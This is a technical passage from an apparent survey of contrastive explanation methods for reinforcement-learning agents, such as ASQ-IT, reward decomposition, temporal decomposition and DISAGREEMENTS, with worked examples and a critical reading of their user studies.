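Other systems avoid building a foil policy by asking the user for something simpler. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users ask to see what an agent does in a particular kind of situation. In a driving simulation, a user might request clips that start with the agent's car in lane 1 behind another car and end with it in lane 4. They can also add a constraint, such as the agent staying behind a car throughout. The system searches a library of recorded behaviour and plays the clips that match.

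Amitai and colleagues first let people write requests freely, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were often too ambiguous for the system to use. They switched to drop-down menus of concepts chosen by an expert, which still allowed 30,000 different queries about driving. The program converts each selection into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements that use terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". This language could easily express the condition "right until the wall" from the grid world, but the program would use that condition to retrieve clips instead of producing a policy.

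Forty people without special training tried the menus, and the analysis excluded two participants. They matched queries to videos and written descriptions, with four options per question, and did better than chance on all six. About 90% got four of the questions right. Most errors came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint. So people could use the menus, but this study did not test whether the clips helped them understand the agent.

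A second study, with 13 graduate students, addressed that question more directly. The researchers built a driving agent that behaved normally until its car was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT to look for the trigger. The other five searched for it in 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the algorithm from the previous section that picks important and varied moments.

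All the students saw two clips of the fault and proposed explanations before investigating further. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users included the right trigger among their guesses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. After investigating, only one HIGHLIGHTS user gave the exact trigger as a final answer, compared with four ASQ-IT users. Three HIGHLIGHTS users had replaced the right answer with a vaguer one. They couldn't call up the cases they needed to check their ideas, and one complained that watching the same behaviour again would not help because "I need to refute".

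These groups are too small to establish which system works better, and one of the researchers sat with every participant. Still, the difference in method makes sense, because an ASQ-IT user can look for clips in which the agent is above another car but not in lane 2, and see whether the fault still occurs. This provides a contrast, though the user has to make the comparison. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then using ASQ-IT to investigate.

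But ASQ-IT can show only what the agent has done. One student asked for a manoeuvre to see whether the agent would fail at it, and the experimenter had to explain that the system returns only clips that satisfy the query. If a user asked to see the robot at the junction take the short route, there would be no clips to show. The user would learn that the robot doesn't go that way, which they probably already knew, but not why.

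### Asking what condition is missing

A "why not" question can also be about the circumstances in which an agent would have acted differently. *Behaviour trees* control a robot through a branching structure of checks and actions, and *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) gives the example of a caregiver who asks why a robot ended an exercise rather than repeating it for the user. In the formal query, ending the exercise is the fact and repeating it is the foil. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the exercise at 0.7 or lower. This requires no foil policy, because the explanation changes the situation but not the robot's rules. The caregiver learns what would have led to the other decision, but not what would have happened afterwards.

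*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) answers similar questions about teams of agents. Each agent has its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings, so no single policy describes the team. A user can ask when certain agents do a task, what happens after it, or why the agents don't do it under a condition the user supplies.

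For each simulated episode, the method draws a diagram of the tasks, the agents that completed them and the order in which they had to happen. If the diagram doesn't fix the order of two tasks, the method treats it as uncertain. To answer a "why not" question, the method compares the user's condition with the cases in which the agents completed the task, and looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates them. Suppose a user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is done. The explanation might be that task B "may" need to be completed too, where "may" means that the order of B and C is uncertain.

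The diagrams also serve as global summaries. In a search-and-rescue simulation with nine agents and seven tasks, a diagram had 8 nodes, while graphs of each agent's separate behaviour had 534 in total. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because each diagram covers one episode and the graphs cover 100. All 100 episodes produced different diagrams in that setting, so showing only the most frequent one, as the paper suggests, would leave out the other 99.

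In a study of the summaries, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the separate graphs. The questions were about which robots could do a task and in what order. The separate graphs make cooperation between robots hard to see. Participants rated the new summaries higher for completeness, but not significantly higher on the other six measures.

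Another 21 people tested the explanations. They made more correct predictions with them than with the older method on all three kinds of question, and the differences were very large. But the older method leaves out uncertain conditions, and some of the questions depended on them. For one question, participants had to select every task that *could* come next, which would be hard to do from a list of only the certain ones. The study shows that the extra information was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations were easier to understand. Participants also did not choose their own questions. Because the summaries and explanations were tested in separate studies, the results do not show which of the two helps more.

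The explanations may become hard to read in larger problems. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, explanations of when the robots do a task contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

### Asking about a measure of behaviour

Amitai and colleagues hoped users would eventually be able to ask about more abstract things, such as "risky" behaviour. In BXRL, Rachum and colleagues propose a formal way to do this. The user defines a measure m, which takes a policy and returns a number for how strongly the policy shows some behaviour. For the music recommender, m could be the average probability of playing *The Final Countdown* over a sample of queries. Its value would be 0.1, and the user could then ask why it is so high.

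They also define *contrastive behaviours*, which turn a fact and a foil into a single number. One version compares two actions in the same situation o:

m(π) = π(a_P | o) − π(a_Q | o)

The robot at the junction always takes the long route, so its score for "long rather than short" is 1 − 0 = 1. A robot that took the long route 70% of the time and the short route 30% of the time would score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The other version compares the probability of the same action in two situations, for example when someone asks why a car brakes near cyclists but not near pedestrians.

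This makes the question precise without answering it. A score of 1 shows that the robot always prefers the long route, and the trap appears nowhere in the calculation. Rachum and colleagues neither implement nor test an explanation method. They discuss how to adapt three existing ones, including COUNTERPOL, by Deshmukh and colleagues, which looks for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its expected return to a chosen level. The adapted version would look for the policy π′ that minimises

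|m(π′) − m\*| + k · D(π, π′)

where m\* is the level of the behaviour that the user wants, D measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and k sets how much that distance counts. The result would be a foil policy for a user who knows what they want changed but not which actions would change it. If the measure were a car's tendency to cause collisions, for example, the new policy might brake more often when another car is close ahead and otherwise drive as before. Someone could then simulate both policies to see what the change would cost.

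The difficulty is choosing the situations in which to measure the behaviour. Rachum and colleagues describe a measure of overtaking that checks whether a car changes lanes when it is 20 metres behind another. A car that waits until it is 10 metres away would get a low score even if it overtakes just as often. To avoid such mistakes, users would need to know a good deal about how the agent behaves before they could ask why it behaves that way.

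## Measuring the difference by type of reward and by time step

The robot's Q-values take the trap into account, unlike its most probable path. But the totals, 6 for the long route and 4 for the short one, don't show how much of the gap is due to the trap. Several methods therefore split the Q-values by what the rewards are for or by when they arrive. Saulières counts 10 works that express expected outcomes in rewards and 16 that use states.

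### One Q-value for each type of reward

Many reward functions are sums of terms that would mean something to a person. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of the video game Dota 2, where an agent's reward combined more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. Normally the agent receives only their sum. With *reward decomposition*, it receives each type of reward separately and learns a separate Q-value, Q_c, for each type c. The agent still picks the action with the highest total:

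Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, the program subtracts one set of Q-values from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the resulting list a *reward difference explanation* and draw it as a bar chart. For the robot at the junction it looks like this:

| Type of reward | Long route | Short route | Long minus short |
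|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Goal | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Trap | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

The list includes both the trap and the extra time, so the user can see that the robot took the length of the route into account. But the user still has to know the reward scale, because a trap value of −3 could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 or a certain loss of 3. The rows also depend on how the designer divided the reward. The +1 for the goal is a second effect of the trap, since the short route misses the goal only when it ends in the trap. A designer who treated the goal and the trap as one type would get +4 for how the trip ends and −2 for time.

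The split also shows why the robot that estimates the trap catches one trip in fifty chooses badly. Its Q-value of 7.2 for the short route is made up of −2 for time, 9.8 for the goal and −0.6 for the trap. Anyone who knows that the penalty for the trap is 30 can tell from the −0.6 that the robot has underestimated the risk.

### The smallest set of reasons that settles the choice

A chart with ten or more bars may be too much to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It has two parts. The first, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If d is the total size of the disadvantages, the program adds advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds d. The robot's only disadvantage is time, so d is 2. The trap counts for 3, which already exceeds d, so MSX⁺ contains only the trap.

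The second part, MSX⁻, contains the disadvantages that make every advantage in MSX⁺ necessary. The program adds up all the advantages in MSX⁺ except the smallest, calls this sum v, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds v. Here v is 3 − 3 = 0, so MSX⁻ contains time. In words, the robot takes the long route to avoid the trap, although this takes more time.

If the trap caught only 6% of trips, the differences would be −2 for time, +0.6 for the goal and +1.8 for the trap. The trap alone would no longer outweigh the time, so MSX⁺ would also have to include the goal.

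This shortens an answer differently from Lipton's method, which keeps whatever differs between fact and foil. The goal differs between the two routes, but the minimal explanation drops it because the trap is enough to decide between them. Juozapaitis and colleagues state that both sets will be empty when an action is better in every respect, although their formula as printed would keep the largest advantage. Keeping it seems more helpful, because if both routes took 8 steps, an empty explanation would leave out the trap.

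### Making the Q-values describe one future

An earlier algorithm called HRA learns the Q-value for each type of reward independently, so each one estimates what the agent would earn if it pursued that type and ignored the others. Juozapaitis and colleagues show this failing in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. Their HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 but walked into a wall until time ran out, without going to either the treasure or the gold. Collecting the treasure would have ended the run. Walking into the wall had a higher total because the agent added the value of a later trip to the gold to the value of a later trip to the treasure.

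Another algorithm, SARSA, learns the value of the policy the agent follows during training, including the random actions it takes to explore. The random actions usually stop after training, but the Q-values still reflect them. Making random actions rarer would not solve the problem, because the explanation also needs good values for actions the agent doesn't normally take.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use this update:

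Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_c(s, a) + α · [r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)]

Here r_c is the reward of type c the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and a⁺ is the action with the highest *total* Q-value in s′. The updates for every type of reward use the same a⁺, so all the Q-values assume the same future behaviour. The paper proves that the Q-values converge to the correct values if the program stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover the neural networks that larger tasks require.

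In the grid world, where the researchers could calculate the true values, their method and SARSA both ended up with almost no error. This suggests that SARSA's flaw matters only in some tasks.

The researchers also used the method to look for faults in a spacecraft-landing agent. Near the landing pad, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on *shaping rewards*, the extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. For the HRA agent, some Q-values were positive for types of reward that could only be negative, an error the researchers traced to the training software. An engineer who saw only the totals would probably have missed both problems. But these are the researchers' own case studies, and they don't show whether anyone else would understand the charts.

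### Reward bars in front of 124 people

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested explanations of an agent's choices on 124 people who had never taken an AI course in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). They built a simple war game in which the agent's tank had to attack one of four objects each turn. The agent learned six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. One group saw bars for each type of reward and each possible action, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a fourth saw no explanation.

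At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move and then saw the actual move with their group's explanation, so the bars could help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation on its own made a significant difference. When the researchers pooled the two groups with reward bars and compared them with the two without, the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

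The scoring may have favoured the bars. A quarter of the marks were for understanding that the agent tries to maximise its score, and the tutorial had described the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this aim, 36 had seen the bars, but some of them may have remembered it from the tutorial rather than worked it out from the bars.

A more convincing result comes from an unplanned fault. The researchers trained the agent with SARSA, so it sometimes attacked its own side at random during training. Afterwards it appeared to do so only when it had no other option, yet it still predicted heavy losses from friendly damage, even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the reward bars, which showed the false prediction. They would have struggled to infer it from the agent's moves.

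The bars did not reliably help people predict what the agent would do. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve with practice. At one decision, everyone who had seen only the reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because they overlooked how much the agent weighed its own health. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the study, calls the combination "far from a panacea" because of the mental effort it demanded.

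Participants saw every bar for all four actions and had to find the relevant comparison themselves, so the study did not test minimal explanations. A shorter explanation might have worked better. Reward bars may also be more useful when combined with other material. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) combined them with rollouts in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. They report that in earlier work people did better with reward bars added to a HIGHLIGHTS summary than with the summary alone.

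### When the rewards arrive

Reward bars don't show when the agent expects each reward. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* with a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down is worth 3.52. The values are close, but the rewards arrive quite differently:

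Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes bring 4 points before discounting. The drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

*Temporal Reward Decomposition* changes the agent's neural network so that, for each action, it outputs a list of the next N expected rewards, plus one number for everything later. Together these add up to the ordinary Q-value. Training relies on the fact that a reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next action. The first prediction is therefore trained to match the reward that actually arrives, and each later one to match the discounted prediction one place earlier in the next state's list.

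Splitting the robot's rewards by both type and time reveals something that neither split would show alone. These are the differences between the long route and the short one:

| Type of reward | Steps 1–3 | Step 4 | Steps 5–7 | Step 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Goal | 0 | −9 | 0 | +10 | +1 |
| Trap | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| All types | 0 | −6 | −1.5 | +9.5 | +2 |

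The +1 for the goal is the sum of a loss of 9 at step 4 and a gain of 10 at step 8. The robot reaches the goal later but is more likely to reach it. A split by time alone would give only the bottom row, which shows no sign of the trap.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games to predict rewards in this way. In the runs with reported final scores, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals (for example, 399 against 387 in Breakout). An explanation of a new agent does not quite explain the original, although the researchers found that the two agents' Q-values were close.

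Towers and colleagues then compared two actions in Seaquest, a submarine game. Firing brought a reward slightly earlier than doing nothing, but the expected rewards soon became the same again. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later. They did not test the explanations on users.

### Chances of an event after an action the agent doesn't take

*Temporal Policy Decomposition*, which Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, extends the idea from rewards to events. They define the *expected future outcome* h steps after taking action a in state s as:

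O_h(s, a) = E[o(s_h, a_h, s_(h+1)) | s_0 = s, a_0 = a, π]

The function o can be the reward at a step, or it can be 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't. In the second case, O_h is the probability of the event at step h. The first action can be any action, and the agent follows its policy π afterwards. Step numbers start at 0, so O_3 covers the fourth step. For a fall into the trap on the short route, O_3 is 0.1 and every other value is 0.

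This addresses the main weakness of van der Waa and colleagues' method, since an outcome with a probability of 0.1 stays in the explanation. Nor does the method need a simulator. It learns from experience, using *fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning*. Let Q_h be the expected total of the outcome over the next h steps, with Q_0 equal to 0. After each action, the program updates its estimates:

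Q_h(s, a) ← Q_h(s, a) + α · [o + γ · Q_(h−1)(s′, a′) − Q_h(s, a)]

In words, the total over h steps is what has just happened plus the total over the remaining h − 1 steps. The action a can be a random one that the agent would not normally choose. Only a′ has to come from the agent's policy, and the program can look up what the policy would do in s′ without the agent having to do it. This is how the method estimates the consequences of actions that the agent doesn't take. The program then recovers the outcome at each step by subtraction:

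O_h = (Q_(h+1) − Q_h) / γ^h

Ruggeri and colleagues claim that learning O_h directly would require experience from the agent's own policy. The claim seems too strong, because Towers and colleagues' update learns each step's reward directly in much the same way.

The experiments used a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger before it runs out of fuel. Each move has a 0.1 probability of failing because of traffic, and a failed move still uses fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and deliver them at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and deliver the passenger only after step 18. A person could compare the two charts to find the fuel level at which the policy changes, which would be difficult to see from the Q-values.

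In another state, the researchers compared the taxi's choice, south, with east. After going south, the taxi would probably deliver the passenger at about step 7, but it would have roughly a 0.5 probability of running out of fuel. After going east, it would no longer have enough fuel for the trip and would refuel first. Changing one action therefore changed the taxi's plan, whereas in Seaquest it only delayed a shot.

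### One step down the short route

All these methods compare one action with another and assume that the agent follows its own policy afterwards. That assumption makes no difference if the robot can't leave a route once it has set off. But if the robot could turn back after one step on the short route, it would, because from there turning back is worth 5.5 and carrying on is worth 4.5.

The Q-value of setting off on the short route is now the value of taking one step, coming back and then taking the long route. That takes 10 steps, so the value is 10 − 5 = 5. The foil takes two more steps than the 8-step long route and never reaches the trap, so the reward difference explanation becomes +1 for time and 0 for everything else.

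This is worse than leaving something out. A user who asks why the robot takes the long route rather than the short one would be told that the long route saves time, when it takes four more steps. The calculation correctly compares the long route with taking one step down the short route and coming back, but the user didn't ask about that. A comparison with a foil policy that stays on the short route still gives −2 for time, +1 for the goal and +3 for the trap.

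The *performance-difference identity* connects the two kinds of contrast. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps and credits the result to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). If both policies always take the same action in a given state, it reads:

J(π_t) − J(π_f) = Σ_h Σ_s d_h(s) · [Q_t(s, π_t(s)) − Q_t(s, π_f(s))]

J is a policy's expected return from the start, π_t is the agent's policy and π_f is the foil policy. The bracket is an ordinary one-action contrast, using the agent's Q-values. The weight d_h(s) is the probability that the *foil* policy is in state s at step h. The difference in expected return between the two policies is therefore the weighted sum of these contrasts over all the states the foil policy visits.

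To see why, imagine that the robot follows the foil policy for a while and then switches back to its own. If it switches immediately, it gets 6. If it switches after one step, it gets 5, and if it never switches, it gets 4. Each extra step under the foil policy changes the return by one bracket, and the changes add up to the full difference. The identity also holds for each type of reward separately:

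| Where the foil departs from the agent's policy | Time | Goal | Trap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the junction | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| One step down the short route | −3 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Whole policy | −2 | +1 | +3 | +2 |

The trap is missing from the first contrast because the robot would still have a chance to avoid it. It appears in the second, where the foil policy continues but the robot would turn back. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) shows that the same relation holds with discounting, but later contrasts count for less.

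An agent that can easily correct a mistake will have small one-action contrasts almost everywhere, even if taking the alternative repeatedly would be disastrous. Thirty departures that each lose 0.1 of reward add up to a loss of 3. The one-action contrast is still the right measure for someone who wants to know how much a single mistake would reduce the reward, such as an operator who might briefly take control.

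Ruggeri and colleagues' update could probably answer the other question too, though their experiments compare only actions. If a′ came from the foil policy instead of the agent's, the program would learn the probability of each event under that policy without needing a simulator.

### Rewards that don't separate and actions nobody tries

Reward decomposition works only if the reward is a sum of terms that people can understand. An agent whose only reward is for winning a game has nothing to split. When there are several terms, they may be shaping rewards that mean little to the user. When the terms exist but the code adds them together, Kim and colleagues have a language model rewrite the code so that it returns each one separately with a short name. The rewritten code could be checked by comparing the sum of the parts with the original reward, though this would not show whether the names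 were accurate.

The split by time doesn't require separable rewards. To use events, Ruggeri and colleagues need only a way to detect them. If exactly one event on the list happens at each step, and each event always brings the same reward, the program can also reconstruct the Q-value by multiplying each event's expected discounted count by its reward and adding the results.

Reliable estimates are harder to get. The convergence proofs for reward decomposition and for Temporal Policy Decomposition both assume that the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly. An agent can do this in a simulated taxi, but no hospital would let it try every drug on every kind of patient.

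The taxi results show why this matters for contrasts. Ruggeri and colleagues compared their predicted probabilities with exact ones and found very small average errors, both for the actions the policy chose and for those it didn't. But the largest errors were often worse for the actions it didn't choose:

| Event | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
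| Pickup | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, which is fair for a typical explanation. But an error of 0.34 in the probability of running out of fuel could reverse the meaning of a contrast, and the user would have no warning. They suggest adding confidence intervals in future work.

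Comparing whole policies requires accurate estimates in more states, because the identity uses the agent's Q-values in every state the foil policy visits. After training, the robot always takes the long route, so it never visits the state one step down the short route. But the only contrast that includes the trap depends on the robot's Q-values in that state.

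## Summaries of where two policies differ

When two policies already exist, each can serve as the foil for the other, so a foil doesn't have to be constructed. For example, a buyer may be choosing between two self-driving cars, or a developer may have trained the same agent with two reward functions. A simulation of one policy can reach states that the other would never visit. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) summarises two agents together by showing states in which they would act differently, using an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS.

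### Why two good agents can look alike

Separate summaries of two agents may not show how they differ. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, would show each agent at the moments when a wrong action would most reduce its expected return. Those moments, such as escaping danger or reaching a goal, are often the same for both agents, and two competent agents will probably act the same way in them.

Suppose that two robots work in the same building. The careful robot knows that the trap on the short route catches one trip in ten, while the hasty robot believes it catches one in fifty. They therefore choose different routes at the junction with the trap. At junction B from the earlier example, both take the 8-step exit. The later version of HIGHLIGHTS, which compares the best exit with the second best, gives the two junctions these scores:

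| Junction | Score for the careful robot | Score for the hasty robot | Same action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trap | 2 | 1.2 | No |
| B | 16 | 16 | Yes |

If each summary had room for only one junction, both would show B, and the robots would look identical.

Summaries that look different can also be hard to compare. If one shows an agent crossing a road and the other shows an agent crossing a river, the viewer can't tell what either agent would have done in the other's place.

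### One agent leads and the other branches off

DISAGREEMENTS puts both agents in the same situations. It calls one of them the Leader and the other the Disagreer, and works as follows:

1. The Leader acts in a simulation. In every state, the program also looks up what the Disagreer would do.
2. If the two actions differ, the program saves the state and lets the Disagreer act from there for h steps.
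3. The program then restores the saved state, and the Leader continues until the next disagreement or the end of the run.
4. After 10 runs, the program ranks the disagreements and keeps five.

The program then swaps the roles and repeats the process, because the Leader determines which states the program reaches. Suppose the robots can turn back after one step on the short route. If the careful robot leads, it never takes that step, so the program finds only the disagreement at the junction. If the hasty robot leads, the program also finds that the careful robot would turn back after that step, while the hasty one would continue.

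The hasty robot controls the whole branch, so the viewer sees how it would take the short route. This also avoids the problem with one-action contrasts, in which the careful robot would turn back after one step.

The video shows both agents at once, starting a few steps before they separate. Amitai and Amir used clips of 10 states with branches of 5 steps for one game, and clips of 20 states with branches of 10 steps for a driving simulation. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. It also assumes that each agent always takes the action with its highest Q-value, so that a difference in action is a real difference between the policies.

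### Ranking the disagreements

Two agents may disagree hundreds of times, and most of those disagreements may not matter. To rank them, the program first puts the agents' Q-values on the same scale, since agents with different reward functions may value the same state at 5 and at 5,000:

Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

The minimum and maximum cover all of that agent's states and actions, so its best Q-value becomes 1 and its worst becomes 0.

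The scale therefore depends on two extreme values, either of which may be wrong. If an agent's Q-values run from −40 to 10, 6 becomes 0.92 and 4 becomes 0.88. One faulty value of −490, perhaps for an action the agent rarely tried, would change these to 0.992 and 0.988. The gap between them would shrink to a tenth of its size, and the agent's Q-values would affect the ranking much less.

An agent's value for a state is its highest normalised Q-value there. The program adds the values from the Leader and the Disagreer:

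V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s)

It then compares the states that the two agents have reached h steps after they separated:

Importance = |V(last state of the Leader) − V(last state of the Disagreer)|

Amitai and Amir call this *last-state importance*. They chose it because a strong disagreement may have no lasting effect. For example, one driver may overtake on the left and another on the right, each convinced that the other's choice is poor, but a few seconds later they may be in the same position. That disagreement would score close to zero.

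The score is high when both agents would rather be in one of the last states than in the other. This is useful for finding mistakes, but it can hide a difference in preferences. Suppose that one driver wants speed and the other wants distance from other cars, and that each ends up where it wants to be:

| Last state | Value to the fast driver | Value to the cautious driver | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
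| Fast driver's | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Cautious driver's | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The sums are equal, so the importance is 0, even though the agents have nearly opposite preferences. The first version of *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) also proposed a score that would handle this case better. The score, BetTY ("better than you"), is high when each agent rates its own action well above the other agent's. But it would also give a high score to the two drivers who overtake on different sides. The user studies used last-state importance.

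Another weakness is that the value of a state includes only future rewards. If h is 4, the hasty robot's branch ends at the goal or in the trap, and no rewards follow either one. Both outcomes therefore get the same score, and the program does not favour the clip that shows the trap. Adding the rewards from the branch itself would fix this, but the program would then favour the one trip in ten that ends in the trap, and a viewer who saw only that clip might think that the short route always ends there.

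After ranking the disagreements, the program applies three rules to keep the clips varied:

- No two clips may begin or end in the same state.
- The Leader and the Disagreer may not be in the same state one step before the end of a clip.
- Two clips may share only a limited number of states, 3 in the game and 5 in the driving simulation.

The second rule removes clips in which the agents have come back together.

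### Choosing the better Frogger player

In the first user study, participants compared agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. Amitai and Amir trained three agents:

| Agent | Training episodes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Limited vision (less able to detect cars) | 2,000 | 55,000 |
| Mid-range | 1,000 | 50,000 |

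They recruited 74 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to one of the two methods. For each of the three pairs of agents, participants watched two videos and chose the better player, earning a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. In the HIGHLIGHTS group, each video showed one agent. In the DISAGREEMENTS group, each video showed both agents, and the two videos had different Leaders.

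People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries chose correctly more often for every pair of agents. The 2021 version reports effect sizes of 0.488 for the expert against the limited-vision agent (p < 0.0001), 0.486 for the expert against the mid-range agent (p < 0.0001) and 0.244 for the two weaker agents (p = 0.018). Because each answer was either right or wrong, these effect sizes equal the differences in success rates, which were about 49, 49 and 24 percentage points.

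These gains also show that the separate summaries worked badly. If DISAGREEMENTS raised the success rate by 49 points, the rate with HIGHLIGHTS was at most 51%, about what guessing would give. The expert had twice the score of either rival, but its summary included a clip of the frog jumping back and forth between logs, and several participants thought it looked indecisive. A clip that also showed a rival's frog on the same logs would have let viewers see whether the rival did any better.

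The comparison somewhat favours DISAGREEMENTS because each of its clips shows two agents, so participants in that group saw about twice as much behaviour, though Amitai and Amir slowed the videos down to make them easier to follow. Some of the benefit may come from showing the agents side by side rather than from the choice of states. Testing people with side-by-side clips chosen at random would help separate these effects.

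Participants were no more confident or satisfied with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS, so a developer who chose between the methods by asking users which they liked might have missed a 49-point gain.

### Telling drivers apart on a highway

The second study tested whether people could recognise differences in behaviour when neither agent was simply better. The agents drove on a busy highway and all received rewards for avoiding collisions, but they differed in their other rewards:

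- *ClearLane* received rewards for speed and for distance from the car in front.
- *SocialDistance* received rewards for distance from the nearest cars in any direction.
- *FastRight* received rewards for speed and for driving in the rightmost lane, which was at the bottom of the screen.

Another 45 people saw summaries from both methods in random order. They compared FastRight with SocialDistance, and ClearLane with FastRight. For each pair, they answered two questions about which agent showed a certain trait more strongly. Amitai and Amir took the correct answers from the reward functions. They left out the third pair, ClearLane and SocialDistance, because both agents tried to keep their distance from other cars.

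For FastRight and SocialDistance, people did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.014). But most of the gain came from one question. People did poorly on it with HIGHLIGHTS because all the clips of SocialDistance happened to show it in the bottom lane, which FastRight was supposed to prefer.

On one of the questions about ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.187). In some clips ClearLane had no cars ahead, so it drove faster than FastRight and appeared to give less priority to keeping its distance. A non-significant difference among 45 people doesn't show that two methods are equally good, so the evidence is too weak to establish Amitai and Amir's conclusion that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task.

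The highway task may suit the method less well for two reasons. First, the agents differed mainly in their preferences, and last-state importance can overlook such differences, as the example of the fast and cautious drivers shows. Second, the questions were about general tendencies, while the clips show selected moments. For example, ClearLane can prioritize distance from other cars and still drive fast on an empty road. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) also starts from disagreement states and follows both policies for a fixed number of steps, but it uses the outcomes of each pair of paths to describe how the agents' preferences differ.

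Participants did not clearly prefer either method. More of them found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasant to watch.

A summary of disagreements also has two limitations that neither study tested. Like a HIGHLIGHTS summary, it doesn't show frequency, so two agents that differ in 1% of states could produce much the same five clips as two that differ in half of them. It also can't reveal a fault that both agents share. If two self-driving cars both ignored cyclists, a buyer would see no clip of either doing so.

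### Comparing an agent with its earlier version

Updating an agent also creates a second policy to compare. When a user's correction changes an agent's behaviour, the earlier version is the natural foil. Users may need help with this comparison because they may assume their feedback has improved the agent even when the agent has become worse as a result.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested four ways of presenting a policy update. The agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava on its way to a goal. Participants learned the scoring in advance: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for entering lava and −0.1 for each step. They also played three practice rounds.

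Each participant then went through five rounds of feedback. They watched the agent on one board and corrected any action they disagreed with. The program replaced the agent's policy with whichever of several similar policies agreed best with all the corrections so far. These policies came from a set of six that the researchers had trained in advance with different preferences, so the feedback selected a policy rather than training one. Participants learned that an update could make the agent better or worse. What they saw next depended on their group:

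| Group | People | What they saw after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed |
| Same context | 62 | Both versions on the board where they had given feedback |
| Random context | 76 | Both versions on a randomly chosen board |
| Salient contrast | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

The control group got every update automatically, while the other groups could keep the old version. The researchers recruited 308 people and analysed the results of 280, leaving out those who gave no relevant feedback or failed an attention check.

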